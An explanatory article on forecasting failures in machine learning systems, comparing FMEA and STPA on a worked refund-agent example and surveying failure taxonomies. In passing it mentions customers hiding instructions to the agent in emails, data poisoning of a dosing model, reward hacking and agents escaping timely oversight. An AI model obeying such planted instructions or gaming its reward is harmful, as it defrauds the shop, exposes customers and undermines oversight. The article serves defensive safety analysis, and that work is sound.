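# Forecasting the failure modes of machine learning systems, and why it is hard

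## What it means to forecast a failure mode

Failure-mode forecasting means working out, during the design of a machine learning system, how the system could go wrong, so that engineers can change it before it harms anyone. A machine learning system is software in which at least one part, the model, gets its behaviour from patterns in example data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, chatbots, programs that read X-rays and the obstacle detectors on driverless trains. The vocabulary and most of the procedures come from safety engineering, an older field in which people search the designs of aircraft, power plants and medical devices for dangerous situations and add controls against them.

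How well failures can be forecast depends on what the forecast is meant to predict. Engineers may be able to name most of the ways a train's door control could go wrong and still have little idea how often each will happen.

### The terms, through one train door

The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* analyzes a driverless light rail train with a camera at each door. A model predicts from the camera's image whether anyone is standing in the doorway, and the door controller acts on that prediction.

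A *failure mode* is a particular way a system or one of its parts can go wrong. For example, the door model can miss a person who is there or report a person who is not. The *cause* is what brings the failure mode about, such as bad light near the door or training pictures that include no wheelchair users. The *effect* is what the failure mode does to users, other people or the rest of the system. A missed person may get hurt, and a false detection keeps the train at the platform. Engineers who follow the US Department of Defense standard *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) trace each effect upward through the system, from the local effect on the part itself, to the effect one level up, to the end effect on the whole system. When the model misses a passenger, these effects are a false report of a clear doorway, a command to close the door, and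 a trapped passenger.

*Hardening* means changing a system so that a failure becomes rarer, less harmful or easier to catch. Better lamps make the miss rarer, and a pressure sensor in the door catches it. To see how a change helps, a designer can write down the smallest set of events that must coincide before the door traps someone, which safety engineers call a minimal cut set. One such set in *Planning for Mistakes* is a person in the doorway, a defective camera and a failed pressure sensor. A second pressure sensor adds a fourth event to the set. A designer can sometimes remove an event instead. If the door stays open whenever the software that reads the sensor crashes, a crash can no longer trap anyone. These changes don't improve the model, and the chapter recommends treating it as an unreliable component and arranging the rest of the system around its mistakes.

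A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, whether or not any part has failed. Suppose the model correctly classifies a doorway as empty and the controller correctly closes the door, but the door shuts on the bag strap of someone standing on the platform. The strap is too thin to trip the pressure sensor, which its makers designed to ignore small forces so that rubbish in the door would not delay trains. The train is about to leave with that person attached to it, even though every part has met its specification.

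Cases like this matter more as software takes over control, according to the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. Software contributes to accidents mostly by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe, rather than by wearing out as a valve does. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold for landing. The vibration triggers the touchdown sensor, so the computer wrongly registers that the craft has landed and shuts off the thrusters in mid-air. Gupta (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, gives a machine learning example in which a self-driving car steers by lane markings. Someone has removed some of the markings, so the car follows a different set and drives in the wrong lane while keeping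 an accurate distance from the markings it is following.

An analyst who looks only for broken parts will miss all of these. This is one reason safety engineers use both failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), to examine a system part by part, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to look for unsafe commands in a model of who controls what.

### Kinds and rates

Forecasting a failure can mean listing the kinds of failure a system is open to, or estimating how often each kind will occur. The Department of Defense made these separate tasks. In the first, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the failure modes and classify each by the severity of its effect. In the second, criticality analysis, they rank the same modes by severity and probability together. *Design Analysis Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1967), an aerospace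 procedure from the engineering standards body SAE International, normally puts the listing before any prediction of reliability, because the prediction draws on the list.

A good list of failures has high *coverage*, the share of the important failures that it includes, and good estimates have good *calibration*, meaning that the predicted failure rates are close to the rates observed later. A team can do well on one and badly on the other. It might list "misses wheelchair users" but guess the rate wrong by a factor of a hundred, or it might predict the total number of door incidents quite well without noticing that all the victims use wheelchairs.

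Engineers can do the second task for steel axles because they have statistical models of how likely an axle is to break after a given number of years at a given level of corrosion. One axle breaks largely independently of the next, so they can multiply the individual probabilities to estimate the chance that several break. The same goes for simple hardware in the door. If two pressure sensors each fail once in 1,000 closings, independently of each other, both fail together once in a million closings.

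*Planning for Mistakes* explains that most learned models give the same output whenever they get the same input, so a second copy of the door model fails whenever the first does, and multiplying their failure rates does not give the chance that both fail. Even models that different teams train on the same data tend to share mistakes. Mistakes also cluster in particular kinds of cases. The chapter gives the example of an obstacle detector that has an average accuracy of 99.99 per cent but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. If it makes no other mistakes, and a wheelchair user is in the doorway at one closing in 10,000, tests will show 99.99 per cent accuracy. At a stop outside a hospital, where the figure might be one in 500, the same model fails twenty times as often. The chapter therefore recommends that designers assume mistakes will happen and not count on knowing their frequency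 in advance. Monitoring after release gives a better idea of the rate, though future mistakes may not resemble current ones.

### Foreseeable failures and unknown unknowns

Teams make no estimate for some failures because nobody on the team has thought of them. Engineers call these failures *unknown unknowns*. In machine learning, the phrase also has a narrower meaning, used in *Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019), of wrong predictions that a model makes with high confidence. The broad sense is the one that matters for forecasting. Whether a failure is an unknown unknown in this sense depends on who is considering it and when. Six engineers may not think of the trouble with wheelchairs, even though it may be obvious to the first wheelchair user they ask.

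The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act partly settles how hard developers of "high-risk" systems must look for failures. The European Commission's *Article 9*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires providers to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that a system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights in its intended use. They must also estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The duty lasts for the system's whole life and includes further risks found through monitoring after release, but it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information.

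Lawmakers thus made listing risks and estimating them separate steps, and added a third for what the first two missed. They left "reasonably foreseeable" fairly open. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines reasonably foreseeable *misuse* as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, but it does not define a reasonably foreseeable risk. The European Commission's *Recital 65* narrows the behaviour to what is "readily predictable". A passenger who wedges a pushchair in the door to hold the train for a friend would surely count as misuse of this kind. On this wording, the law requires diligence but does not require a complete list of risks.

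The EU's high-risk rules for AI do not bind anyone yet. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, and to AI inside products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review counts AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as stand-alone systems.

### From military hardware to machine learning

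Safety engineering took shape around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many of their losses came from avoidable design flaws (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*). Quality Digest (2024) dates failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to 1949, when the US military issued its first procedure for it. Aerospace engineers adopted the method in the 1960s, and it later spread to the space shuttle and American nuclear power plants. Rismani and colleagues credit safety engineering with significantly reducing accidents in aerospace and medical devices.

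In the foreword to its 1980 standard for failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, the US Department of Defense conceded that the greatest criticism of the method was probably "its limited use in improving designs". Analysts had too often done the work late and in isolation from the designers. The department cancelled the standard in 1998 without a replacement. Richard Harpster, in a reader's comment at Quality Digest, says it was cancelled because it was ineffective, and that military buyers still ask for it.

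The 1980 standard also excludes software. Machine learning researchers took up the practice late. In 2019 Saria and Subbaswamy wrote that the field "fundamentally lacks a framework for reasoning about failures", unlike the disciplines behind bridges and nuclear plants. The same year, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard tried to supply part of such a framework. Their *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) put attacks and accidental failures into a single catalogue, which they described as a living document that might not be complete. Microsoft then required its engineers to write down the threats to a machine learning system before deploying it.

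### What changes when behaviour is learned

The older methods assume that people can say what counts as a failure. The Department of Defense told contractors to define failure for every specified output, in terms of performance parameters and allowable limits. That works for a pump, which must deliver a set flow rate within a set tolerance. It works less well for a feature that suggests replies to emails, another case in *Planning for Mistakes*, because most emails have no single correct reply. A suggestion can be off topic, impolite, gender biased or slow, and someone has to decide where each of these becomes a failure. Gupta points out that this difficulty is almost inherent, since a problem that was easy to specify might not have called for machine learning.

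Missing specifications can be dangerous. Gupta takes an example from a paper by Smith, Denney and Pai in which two aircraft meet head-on in uncontrolled airspace. Human pilots know the convention that both bank right. An automated system might have learned from other encounters that banking left avoids collisions, a rule that works in many situations but would be fatal in this one. Siva Kumar and colleagues call this kind of outcome an unintentional failure, which they define as "formally correct but completely unsafe".

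A model's outputs also vary. Many classifiers give the same output whenever they get the same input, but real inputs are seldom identical, and Saria and Subbaswamy note that a change to an image too small for a person to see can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Chatbots usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same question may get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Performance also depends on the setting. Saria and Subbaswamy cite a model for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays that did well on data from the hospital where it was trained but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. One successful test run is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a model than for a pump.

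Another difficulty is that the developer of a general-purpose model often does not know where it will be used, whereas a train door's designer knows what the door is for. The European Commission's text of the Act describes such models as able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks and to fit into many other systems. The developer can list failure modes, such as "states a false fact", but cannot trace them to an end effect, because the same false fact might spoil a pub quiz or enter a patient's notes. Severity, and therefore the ranking of what to fix first, depends on decisions that other companies have not yet made.

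### Why early discovery usually costs less

At the design stage, adding a pressure sensor to the train door only means adding a part to the design. After release, the operator has to take trains out of service, refit every door and test the fleet again, and the door may already have injured someone. Rismani and colleagues observe that people often recognise the harms of machine learning systems only after they happen, when mitigation is much harder and costlier.

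Leveson explains why problems cost more to fix the later they are found. Many of today's problems are in the requirements, which state what the system must do, and changing these late can make a whole project fail. Changing a finished design is also very likely to introduce new faults. The expense then affects how honest people are about risk, because a team that can no longer afford to fix a serious problem is under pressure not to find one. Her example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that crashed at Kandahar in 2006. The accident report concluded that the safety work had concentrated on showing the aircraft was safe, when it should have been identifying features that might make it unsafe.

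The rule has more exceptions in software than in aircraft. If an email program suggests something offensive, its owner can add the word to a banned list that afternoon, and the user who saw the suggestion can ignore it. Early analysis is most useful when the harm is permanent or the flaw is in the training data. Fixing a flaw in the data means collecting new examples and retraining. Saria and Subbaswamy warn that an updated model may lose things it had previously learned, so the team has to check again for failures it had already ruled out.

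## Two procedures for finding failures at the design stage

A team that brainstorms failures is likely to find the ones it already worries about. FMEA and STPA make the search more systematic. FMEA starts from the system's parts or functions, while STPA starts from the outcomes the team wants to prevent. The difference is easiest to see when a team applies both to the same design.

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to handle refund requests. The model will run as an agent, meaning that it can operate other software as well as write text. It reads a customer's email, looks up the order record and checks the claim against the shop's refund policy. If the claim is valid and for £100 or less, the agent tells the payment service to refund the money and replies to the customer. Larger claims go to a clerk, who also handles customers' phone calls. A manager sets the policy, reads a report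 of the day's refunds every evening and can pause the agent.

### FMEA on the refund agent

Rismani and colleagues set out failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for machine learning in seven steps. A team lists the system's functions and the ways each could fail. For every failure mode, it records the effect, the cause and the controls that might catch it. It scores the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the chance of detection, each from 1 to 10. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, then decides what to change, starting with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

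Published scales for the detection score run in opposite directions. The multiplication only makes sense if 10 means hardest to detect. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) uses the score this way, and so does a radiotherapy report, *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which defines it as the likelihood that a failure will remain undetected. The scale that Rismani and colleagues give runs from least to most likely to be detected. So does the five-point scale that Sulaman, Beer and colleagues used on a car's collision-avoidance system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017). On a ten-point scale that runs this way, a failure with a severity of 8 and a likelihood of 3 gets 8 × 3 × 10 = 240 if the controls nearly always catch it and 8 × 3 × 1 = 24 if they hardly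 ever do, so the team would start with the problem it already had under control.

Three rows for the refund agent might look like this, with invented scores and 10 as the hardest to detect:

| Function | Failure mode | Effect (severity) | Cause (likelihood) | Current control (detection) | Risk priority number | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the claim against the policy | Approves a claim that the policy excludes | Shop loses up to £100 (3) | Customer gives a moving reason for an exception (8) | Manager skims the daily total, and the customer has no reason to complain (8) | 192 | Have ordinary code check the purchase date and type of item first |
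| Reply to the customer | Includes another customer's name and address | Breach of privacy, possibly danger to that person (8) | Agent opened a similar order while searching for the right one (3) | None, unless the recipient reports it (8) | 192 | Let the agent open only the sender's own orders |
| Find the order | Picks the wrong order from the same customer | Refund of the wrong amount (4) | Email gives no order number (6) | Reply names the item, so most customers notice (3) | 72 | Ask the customer to confirm the item |

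Each row covers one cause, so tables grow quickly. For example, a customer might also get an excluded claim approved by hiding instructions to the model in the email. That would need its own row, because it has a different likelihood and may need a different fix. Sulaman and colleagues consider the restriction to single causes a general limitation of the method, since some effects occur only when two things go wrong together.

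The team scores the rows again after choosing its actions. If ordinary code checks the purchase date and the type of item, the likelihood score for approving an excluded claim might drop from 8 to 2, and the risk priority number from 192 to 48. The PTCOG report makes a similar comparison for radiotherapy, giving each failure one number with no quality check and others under three kinds of check. This lets a team see what a control is supposed to achieve before putting it in place.

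### What is wrong with the risk priority number

Two of the rows have the same risk priority number, 192, though one is a frequent small loss of money and the other is a rare disclosure of somebody's home address. A shop might decide these are equally urgent, but the fact that their ratings multiply to the same number is not a good reason to do so.

The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), which also tested FMEA in two English hospitals, concludes that multiplying such scores is mathematically invalid. On the study's own likelihood scale, for example, 5 stands for one failure every six months, 8 for one a month and 9 for one every three or four days. Going from 5 to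 8 therefore makes the failure six times as common, and going from 8 to 9 makes it roughly eight times as common. If severity and detection both stay at 5, the risk priority number rises from 125 to 200 in the first step and from 200 to 225 in the second, so the bigger jump in frequency adds only a third as much to the number.

Shebl and colleagues also report several faults that the engineering writer Bowles had pointed out. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products of three scores, so 88 per cent of the range is empty. No multiple of 11 can occur, and neither can any number between 900 and 1,000. The smallest possible reduction from 1,000 is therefore to 900, which may look like solid progress. Many products also arise in several ways. Twenty-four ordered combinations of scores give 72, the product in the table, including some with a severity of 9 and a likelihood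 of 1 and others with a severity of 1 and a likelihood of 9.

Small changes of opinion can also reorder the list. Excluded claims score 3, 8 and 8, and leaked addresses score 8, 3 and 8, so both have a product of 192. Suppose the team decides that both effects are slightly worse than it had thought, and adds one point of severity to each. Leaked addresses now rank below excluded claims, at 9 × 3 × 8 = 216 against 4 × 8 × 8 = 256. The extra point adds the product of the other two scores, which is 24 for leaked addresses and 64 for excluded claims.

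Engineers know about some of these problems and multiply anyway. The PTCOG report describes its likelihood and detection scales as highly non-linear, but keeps the multiplication for consistency and ease of comparison. The number can still help start a debate about which row matters more, as long as somebody checks the severity column separately. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts FMEA to sort the failures of AI agents already in operation. Its score multiplies severity, probability and exposure, but any failure at the two highest severity levels triggers human review. Under such a rule, someone would review the leaked address whatever its total score.

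Bowles argued that comparing two risk priority numbers generally requires cost data, to show how much a reduction on one scale is worth relative to a reduction on another. The shop could probably estimate the cost of excluded refunds. Estimating the cost of the leaked address would be harder, but any disagreement would at least be about how much harm the leak does.

Using a language model to fill in the table does not avoid the problem. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that language models speed up drafting and suggest failures, but lists inconsistent scores for severity, occurrence and detection among their main limitations.

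### STPA on the same agent

STPA has no scores to multiply. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, the method's manual, divide it into four steps, beginning with the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable. The shop might list three:

- L1: The shop loses money.
- L2: A customer goes without money they are owed.
- L3: A customer's private details reach someone else.

The team then lists the hazards, linking each to a loss. One hazard is that the shop has paid a customer more than it owes them (L1), and another is that a valid claim has gone unpaid for more than fourteen days (L2). An overpayment becomes a loss only if the customer keeps the money. The shop can't control that, but it can control whether it overpays, which is why Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses. They also advise against naming individual parts of the system at this stage. "The model misreads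 an email" is one possible cause of an overpayment, and a team that writes it down as the hazard may stop looking for others. They suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. They also suggest leaving out the word "unsafe", because the list should define what unsafe means.

Negating a hazard gives a constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy. In this case, the shop must not pay a customer more than it owes them. A second constraint is that if the shop does overpay, it must find out and stop any further payment.

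In the second step the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom and what information comes back. The manager is at the top, sending commands down to the agent and the clerk and receiving the evening report. The agent and the clerk can both order refunds from the payment service. Both check an order's record to see what has already happened to it. To draw the arrow from the record, the team has to ask how refunds get into it. In this shop, the payment service copies over the day's refunds once a night.

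In the third step the team goes through every command and asks how it could lead to a hazard. Thomas groups the possibilities into four types, which for this system would include:

- **Not given:** the agent does not order a refund when the customer is owed one.
- **Wrongly given:** the agent orders a refund when an earlier refund for the same item is already on its way.
- **Badly timed:** the agent orders a refund before the shop has received the returned goods.
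- **Wrong duration:** the manager ends a pause before anyone has fixed the fault. (A refund order has no duration, so this type applies only to the pause.)

These are the *unsafe control actions*. The "when" and "before" clauses matter most, because ordering a refund is the agent's job and is dangerous only in certain circumstances.

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about. STPA analysts call these explanations *loss scenarios*. In one scenario for the second refund, a customer emails in the morning about a broken £80 kettle, and the agent correctly orders a refund. By the afternoon no money has arrived, so the customer writes again. The agent checks the order record, which shows no refund because the payment service copies refunds to it only at night, and orders another £80. Both payments are under the £100 limit, and the shop has paid £160 for one kettle.

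The team can add a more specific hazard to its list: an order has a refund in progress that its record does not show. A customer who gets impatient and asks again can then be overpaid. None of the three FMEA rows includes this hazard. The agent found the right order, applied the policy correctly and sent an accurate reply. A thorough FMEA team might have listed "record is out of date" as a failure of the order record, but the designers specified a nightly update, so a record that is a few hours behind is working as intended. A better language model would not help, because the agent read the record correctly. The shop needs the payment service to count refunds in progress and refuse any new refund that would take the total above what the customer paid.

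Analysts who follow the manual also look for scenarios in which somebody gives a safe command and the system does not carry it out. For example, the agent might order a refund and tell the customer the money is coming, but the payment service rejects the refund because the customer's card has expired. If the agent gets no message about the rejection, the customer goes unpaid and the shop believes the matter is closed.

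Every new control then needs the same analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems containing machine learning, gives the example of an output check that suppresses correct answers. The shop's new limit could similarly block a correct refund when a customer is owed return postage on top of the price of the kettle.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

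*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapted form of STPA to analyse a calendar agent, the closest published match to the refund agent. The agent resolves scheduling clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the email to colleagues reveals the appointment. The agent is supposed to read the calendar, move meetings and notify people, but the harm here comes from passing information from one tool to another.

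Doshi and colleagues started from what each person wanted from the system. The user wanted privacy and the other attendees wanted prompt notice of changes, so the losses were leaked information and late notice. They turned these into two rules that software could enforce outside the model. No email may contain details that are private to people other than the recipient, and every change to an event must lead directly to one email to each attendee. Depending on the rule, the software blocks an action, requires it, allows it or asks the user to confirm. They then described the system in Alloy, a language for checking logical models. Without the rules, the checker quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none up to the length it searched, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people.

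That is a stronger result than a filter that usually catches leaks, but it applies to a model of the agent. The team had not yet built the software to intercept a real agent's actions. The guarantee also depends on correct labels for private data, and it covers only the hazards that somebody thought to write rules for. A comparable rule for the refund agent would require it to check for pending refunds immediately before issuing each new one.

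Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, used STPA to find hazards in the way people use a model. They studied three systems: a statistical model that warns doctors about sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. An audit of the sepsis model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, but a doctor who trusts it too much or misunderstands an alert could still make the wrong diagnosis. The control structure also has to show whether hospital policy lets doctors ignore an alert, which makes the model an adviser, or requires them to act on it, which in effect puts the model in control of the doctor.

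The four steps could be applied to all three systems, though Rismani and colleagues had to widen the list of losses to include things like creativity and patients' autonomy. They also added a kind of loss scenario that conventional STPA usually omits, in which retraining or wider use changes what a system can do faster than anyone updates the safeguards. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against existing research and with experts. This is decent evidence that STPA produces a sensible list of hazards for AI systems, but it doesn't show what share of the harms that later occurred would have been on that list.

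*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI coding agents that work inside the company developing them, using an imaginary company modelled on public documents from real ones. The main problem was timing. One of the unsafe control actions in the analysis is an oversight team ordering an agent to stop after it has done damage. The team may make the right decision too late because the warning sat in a queue or the company's approval process was slow. The manager of the refund agent has the same problem, because pausing the agent after reading the evening report cannot stop that morning's refunds.

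Carlucci and colleagues also applied a related method for analysing early plans to the public documents. They found a named role with authority to widen the use of a model before an audit, but no role with authority to narrow it. They point out that a company may have such a person without saying so in public. They had no operational data to confirm that any of the hazards they found occur in practice, and they expect other analysts working from the same documents to draw different diagrams and find different hazards.

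One response to this dependence on the analyst is to supply more prompts. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts about what could go wrong at each point in a simple control loop if AI were involved. The prompts cover the controller's decisions, its model of the situation, its sensors and the delays between them. They tried the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts do not yet cover systems with several AI agents or AI that modifies its own training, which may be the cases where an analyst most needs help. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA's steps to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because the steps fit a trained policy less well than they fit engineered parts.

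Some teams now use language models to do the analysis, which creates another system to analyse. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool. The hazards include unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with known errors. Both come from the software around the model, so a better model would not remove them.

### What each procedure finds and costs

Leveson and Thomas both helped to develop STPA. They write that in every comparison with older methods, including the form of FMEA that adds a criticality ranking, STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. Two independent comparisons were less favorable to STPA.

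Sulaman and colleagues applied both procedures to the same collision-avoidance system, which warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, and each found some that the other missed. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards had a match in the STPA list, so eight were found only by FMEA. The paper's text gives the number found only by STPA as nine, but its hazard-by-hazard comparison shows eleven, because some STPA hazards matched two FMEA hazards. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for late or missing messages between parts. FMEA found many software hazards, which some advocates of STPA had said it could not do. One person did the STPA and another did the FMEA, so some of the difference in results may come from the people rather than the procedures.

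*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) had more participants, but they were less experienced. Twenty-one students in three groups looked for software safety requirements in a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system. The methods were STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. STPA had a mean "recall" of 0.44, against 0.33 for FMEA and 0.23 for fault trees. These figures add up to 1 because they are shares of all the requirements that the students wrote down, rather than of all those there were to find. They show that the STPA groups wrote down more requirements, but not how many all three methods missed.

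The STPA sessions also took longer, averaging 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA. The students produced about a third more requirements with STPA in about a quarter more time, so their output per minute was nearly the same with both methods. This doesn't support the claim that STPA is much cheaper, though it may be with practice, or once a company counts the savings from avoiding late redesigns.

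On larger systems, the amount of work in STPA depends mostly on the number of commands, which STPA calls control actions. In an example from *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same rate, a refund agent with five commands would have 20 unsafe control actions and 80 loss scenarios. Newcomers can also get stuck when they have to invent the scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for writing them, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. The work in FMEA grows with the number of parts and causes, and the analyst in the collision-avoidance study rated assigning the risk scores as its hardest step. The practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed in 2022 liked the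 structure of both methods but worked in companies that move too fast for either to fit easily.

The procedures also differ in how they treat likelihood. FMEA assigns it a number, even if that number is a guess and the multiplication then distorts it. STPA is a worst-case method and has no step for estimating likelihood. Its results can still be ranked by severity because each one traces back to a loss, so a team that cares more about privacy than money can start with the hazards that lead to L3. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their results, arguing that estimates made from public information would look more precise than they were.

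A sensible team would probably start with STPA for the refund agent, because the control structure exists on paper before anyone has chosen a model, when it is still easy to move the refund limit into the payment service. FMEA becomes more useful once there are particular parts to examine, such as the search that finds the customer's order. The shop can't use either procedure to estimate how many people write twice about the same kettle in one day, but it can get a fair idea from its old emails.

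## How categories of failure make hardening more systematic

FMEA and STPA both rely on analysts to think of what could go wrong. A *failure taxonomy*, a set of categories for sorting failure modes, gives them somewhere to start. A shop that has never had trouble with dishonest customers might not ask how one could cheat its refund agent, but it would probably notice an empty column headed "deliberate trick" in its table of failure modes.

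Taxonomies also give teams shared names for failures, which makes it easier to compare notes. A manager can use a taxonomy to spot whole categories that nobody has tested. Grouping similar failures in a table makes it easier to notice when one change would address several of them.

### A grid for the refund agent

The table below sorts the refund agent's failures by part of the job and by four broad categories, which makes 16 cells to check. Seven entries appeared in the FMEA and STPA examples. The seven in italics came from checking the cells that were still empty. The letters stand for fixes.

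| Part of the job | Missing or outdated information | Model's own mistake | Deliberate trick | Wrong timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order | Record omits a refund in progress (A) | Picks the wrong order from the same customer | *Customer quotes a stranger's order number* (B) | Nothing found |
| Check the policy | *Uses last month's policy* (E) | Approves an excluded claim (C) | Email hides instructions to the model (C) | Nothing found |
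| Order the refund | Card has expired and the agent gets no message about it (D) | *Refunds £90 on a £9 order* (A) | *Customer splits a £180 claim into two of £90* | Pays before the goods come back (C) |
| Reply to the customer | *Quotes last month's policy when refusing a claim* (E) | Gives another customer's address (B) | *Customer talks the agent into revealing a stranger's address* (B) | *Promises the money before the payment service accepts the refund* (D) |

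- **A** (two cells): The payment service limits total refunds, including those in progress, to what the customer paid.
- **B** (three cells): The agent can open only the sender's own orders.
- **C** (three cells): Ordinary code checks the purchase date, the type of item and the arrival of returned goods before any refund.
- **D** (two cells): The agent waits for the payment service's answer before it replies.
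- **E** (two cells): The agent loads the current policy afresh for every claim.

Five fixes deal with 12 of the 14 failures. The other two need a fix each: the agent can ask the customer to confirm the item, and the shop can total a customer's claims on an order before applying the £100 limit. A team working through a list without categories might have ended up with 14 separate fixes, though a good engineer would have spotted some of the overlaps.

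These counts depend on how the team drew the grid. An entry means only that somebody has thought of one failure in that cell, and the cell for the model's mistakes about policy could probably hold dozens. The grid also has no row for the clerk, so it doesn't prompt the team to consider that a customer who emails the agent and then phones the clerk about the same kettle could be refunded twice. Fix A would prevent the double payment because both refunds go through the payment service, but the team didn't choose it for that reason.

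### Attacks and accidents in one scheme

Fix B stops an honest mix-up and two kinds of snooping. A company that assigned the mix-up to its safety team and the snooping to its security team might never notice that one fix stops both. This is a good argument for the scheme that Siva Kumar and colleagues published in 2019, which lists 11 deliberate attacks and six unintended failures together.

One of the attacks is *poisoning*, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. In one cited example, researchers added malicious samples, at a rate of 8 per cent, to the data behind a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. This changed the dose by about 75 per cent for half the patients. One of the unintended failures is *reward hacking*, in which a system that learns by trial and error earns its reward in a way its designers did not want.

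Some of the attacks have accidental counterparts. An attacker can add noise to an X-ray so that the model's answer changes from normal to abnormal, and ordinary noise or a change in brightness can also spoil an image. A hospital could guard against both by having a radiologist read each scan before treatment starts. The distinction still matters for other defences, because a model that copes well with poor images may still fail against an attacker who looks for its weak spots.

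Siva Kumar and colleagues tested an early version of the taxonomy on security and machine learning teams at Microsoft and on 23 outside partners. Software developers and lawyers often likened the failures to familiar attacks such as data theft. The taxonomy therefore records whether each attack involves unauthorised access in the traditional sense, and seven of the 11 do not. For instance, someone can recover private training data from a model just by sending it carefully chosen queries, as any customer could. An investigator who treats this as ordinary data theft will look for a break-in that never happened. A companion document, called a bug bar, rates each vulnerability alongside those of ordinary software, so that incident responders can use their existing procedures.

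Safety engineers had doubts about the list. In *Failure Modes in ML*, posted to a mailing list for the profession, Pai (2019) observed that many entries describe how a machine learning component fails, while others describe faults in its development process, which would be causes of the failures. Pai asked whether it was common to combine the two. In the same thread, Jones (2019) suggested that "A Brief List of Some Failure Modes in Machine Learning" would be a better title for the work.

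Pai's point applies most clearly to the entry "Incomplete Testing". If nobody tested the refund agent on emails in Welsh, that explains why the shop did not find out that the agent misreads Welsh, but the failure is the misreading. In an FMEA table, the missing test belongs in the column for causes, and a team that gives it its own row will count the same problem twice. Mixing causes with failures does less harm in a checklist, since a reminder to test in realistic conditions is useful wherever it appears. Microsoft has since published separate taxonomies for AI agents, in 2025 and 2026.

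### Categories drawn from recorded failures

Siva Kumar and colleagues collected examples of failures mainly from research papers. Mert Cemri and colleagues used records of running systems to develop the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), published in 2025. In a multi-agent system, several AI agents pass messages to one another. For example, one agent might write a program while another tests it.

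Six annotators studied 200 *traces*, the full records of individual runs, from seven open-source systems for building such teams of agents. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The annotators used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers build up categories from what they read instead of starting with a fixed set. They arrived at 14 failure modes in three groups:

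- **System design**, which includes disobeying the task specification, repeating steps and losing the history of the conversation.
- **Misalignment between agents**, which includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification.
- **Task verification**, which includes stopping too early and checking the result incompletely or wrongly.

Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. A score of 0.88 is high, but the sample was small and the annotators belonged to the project.

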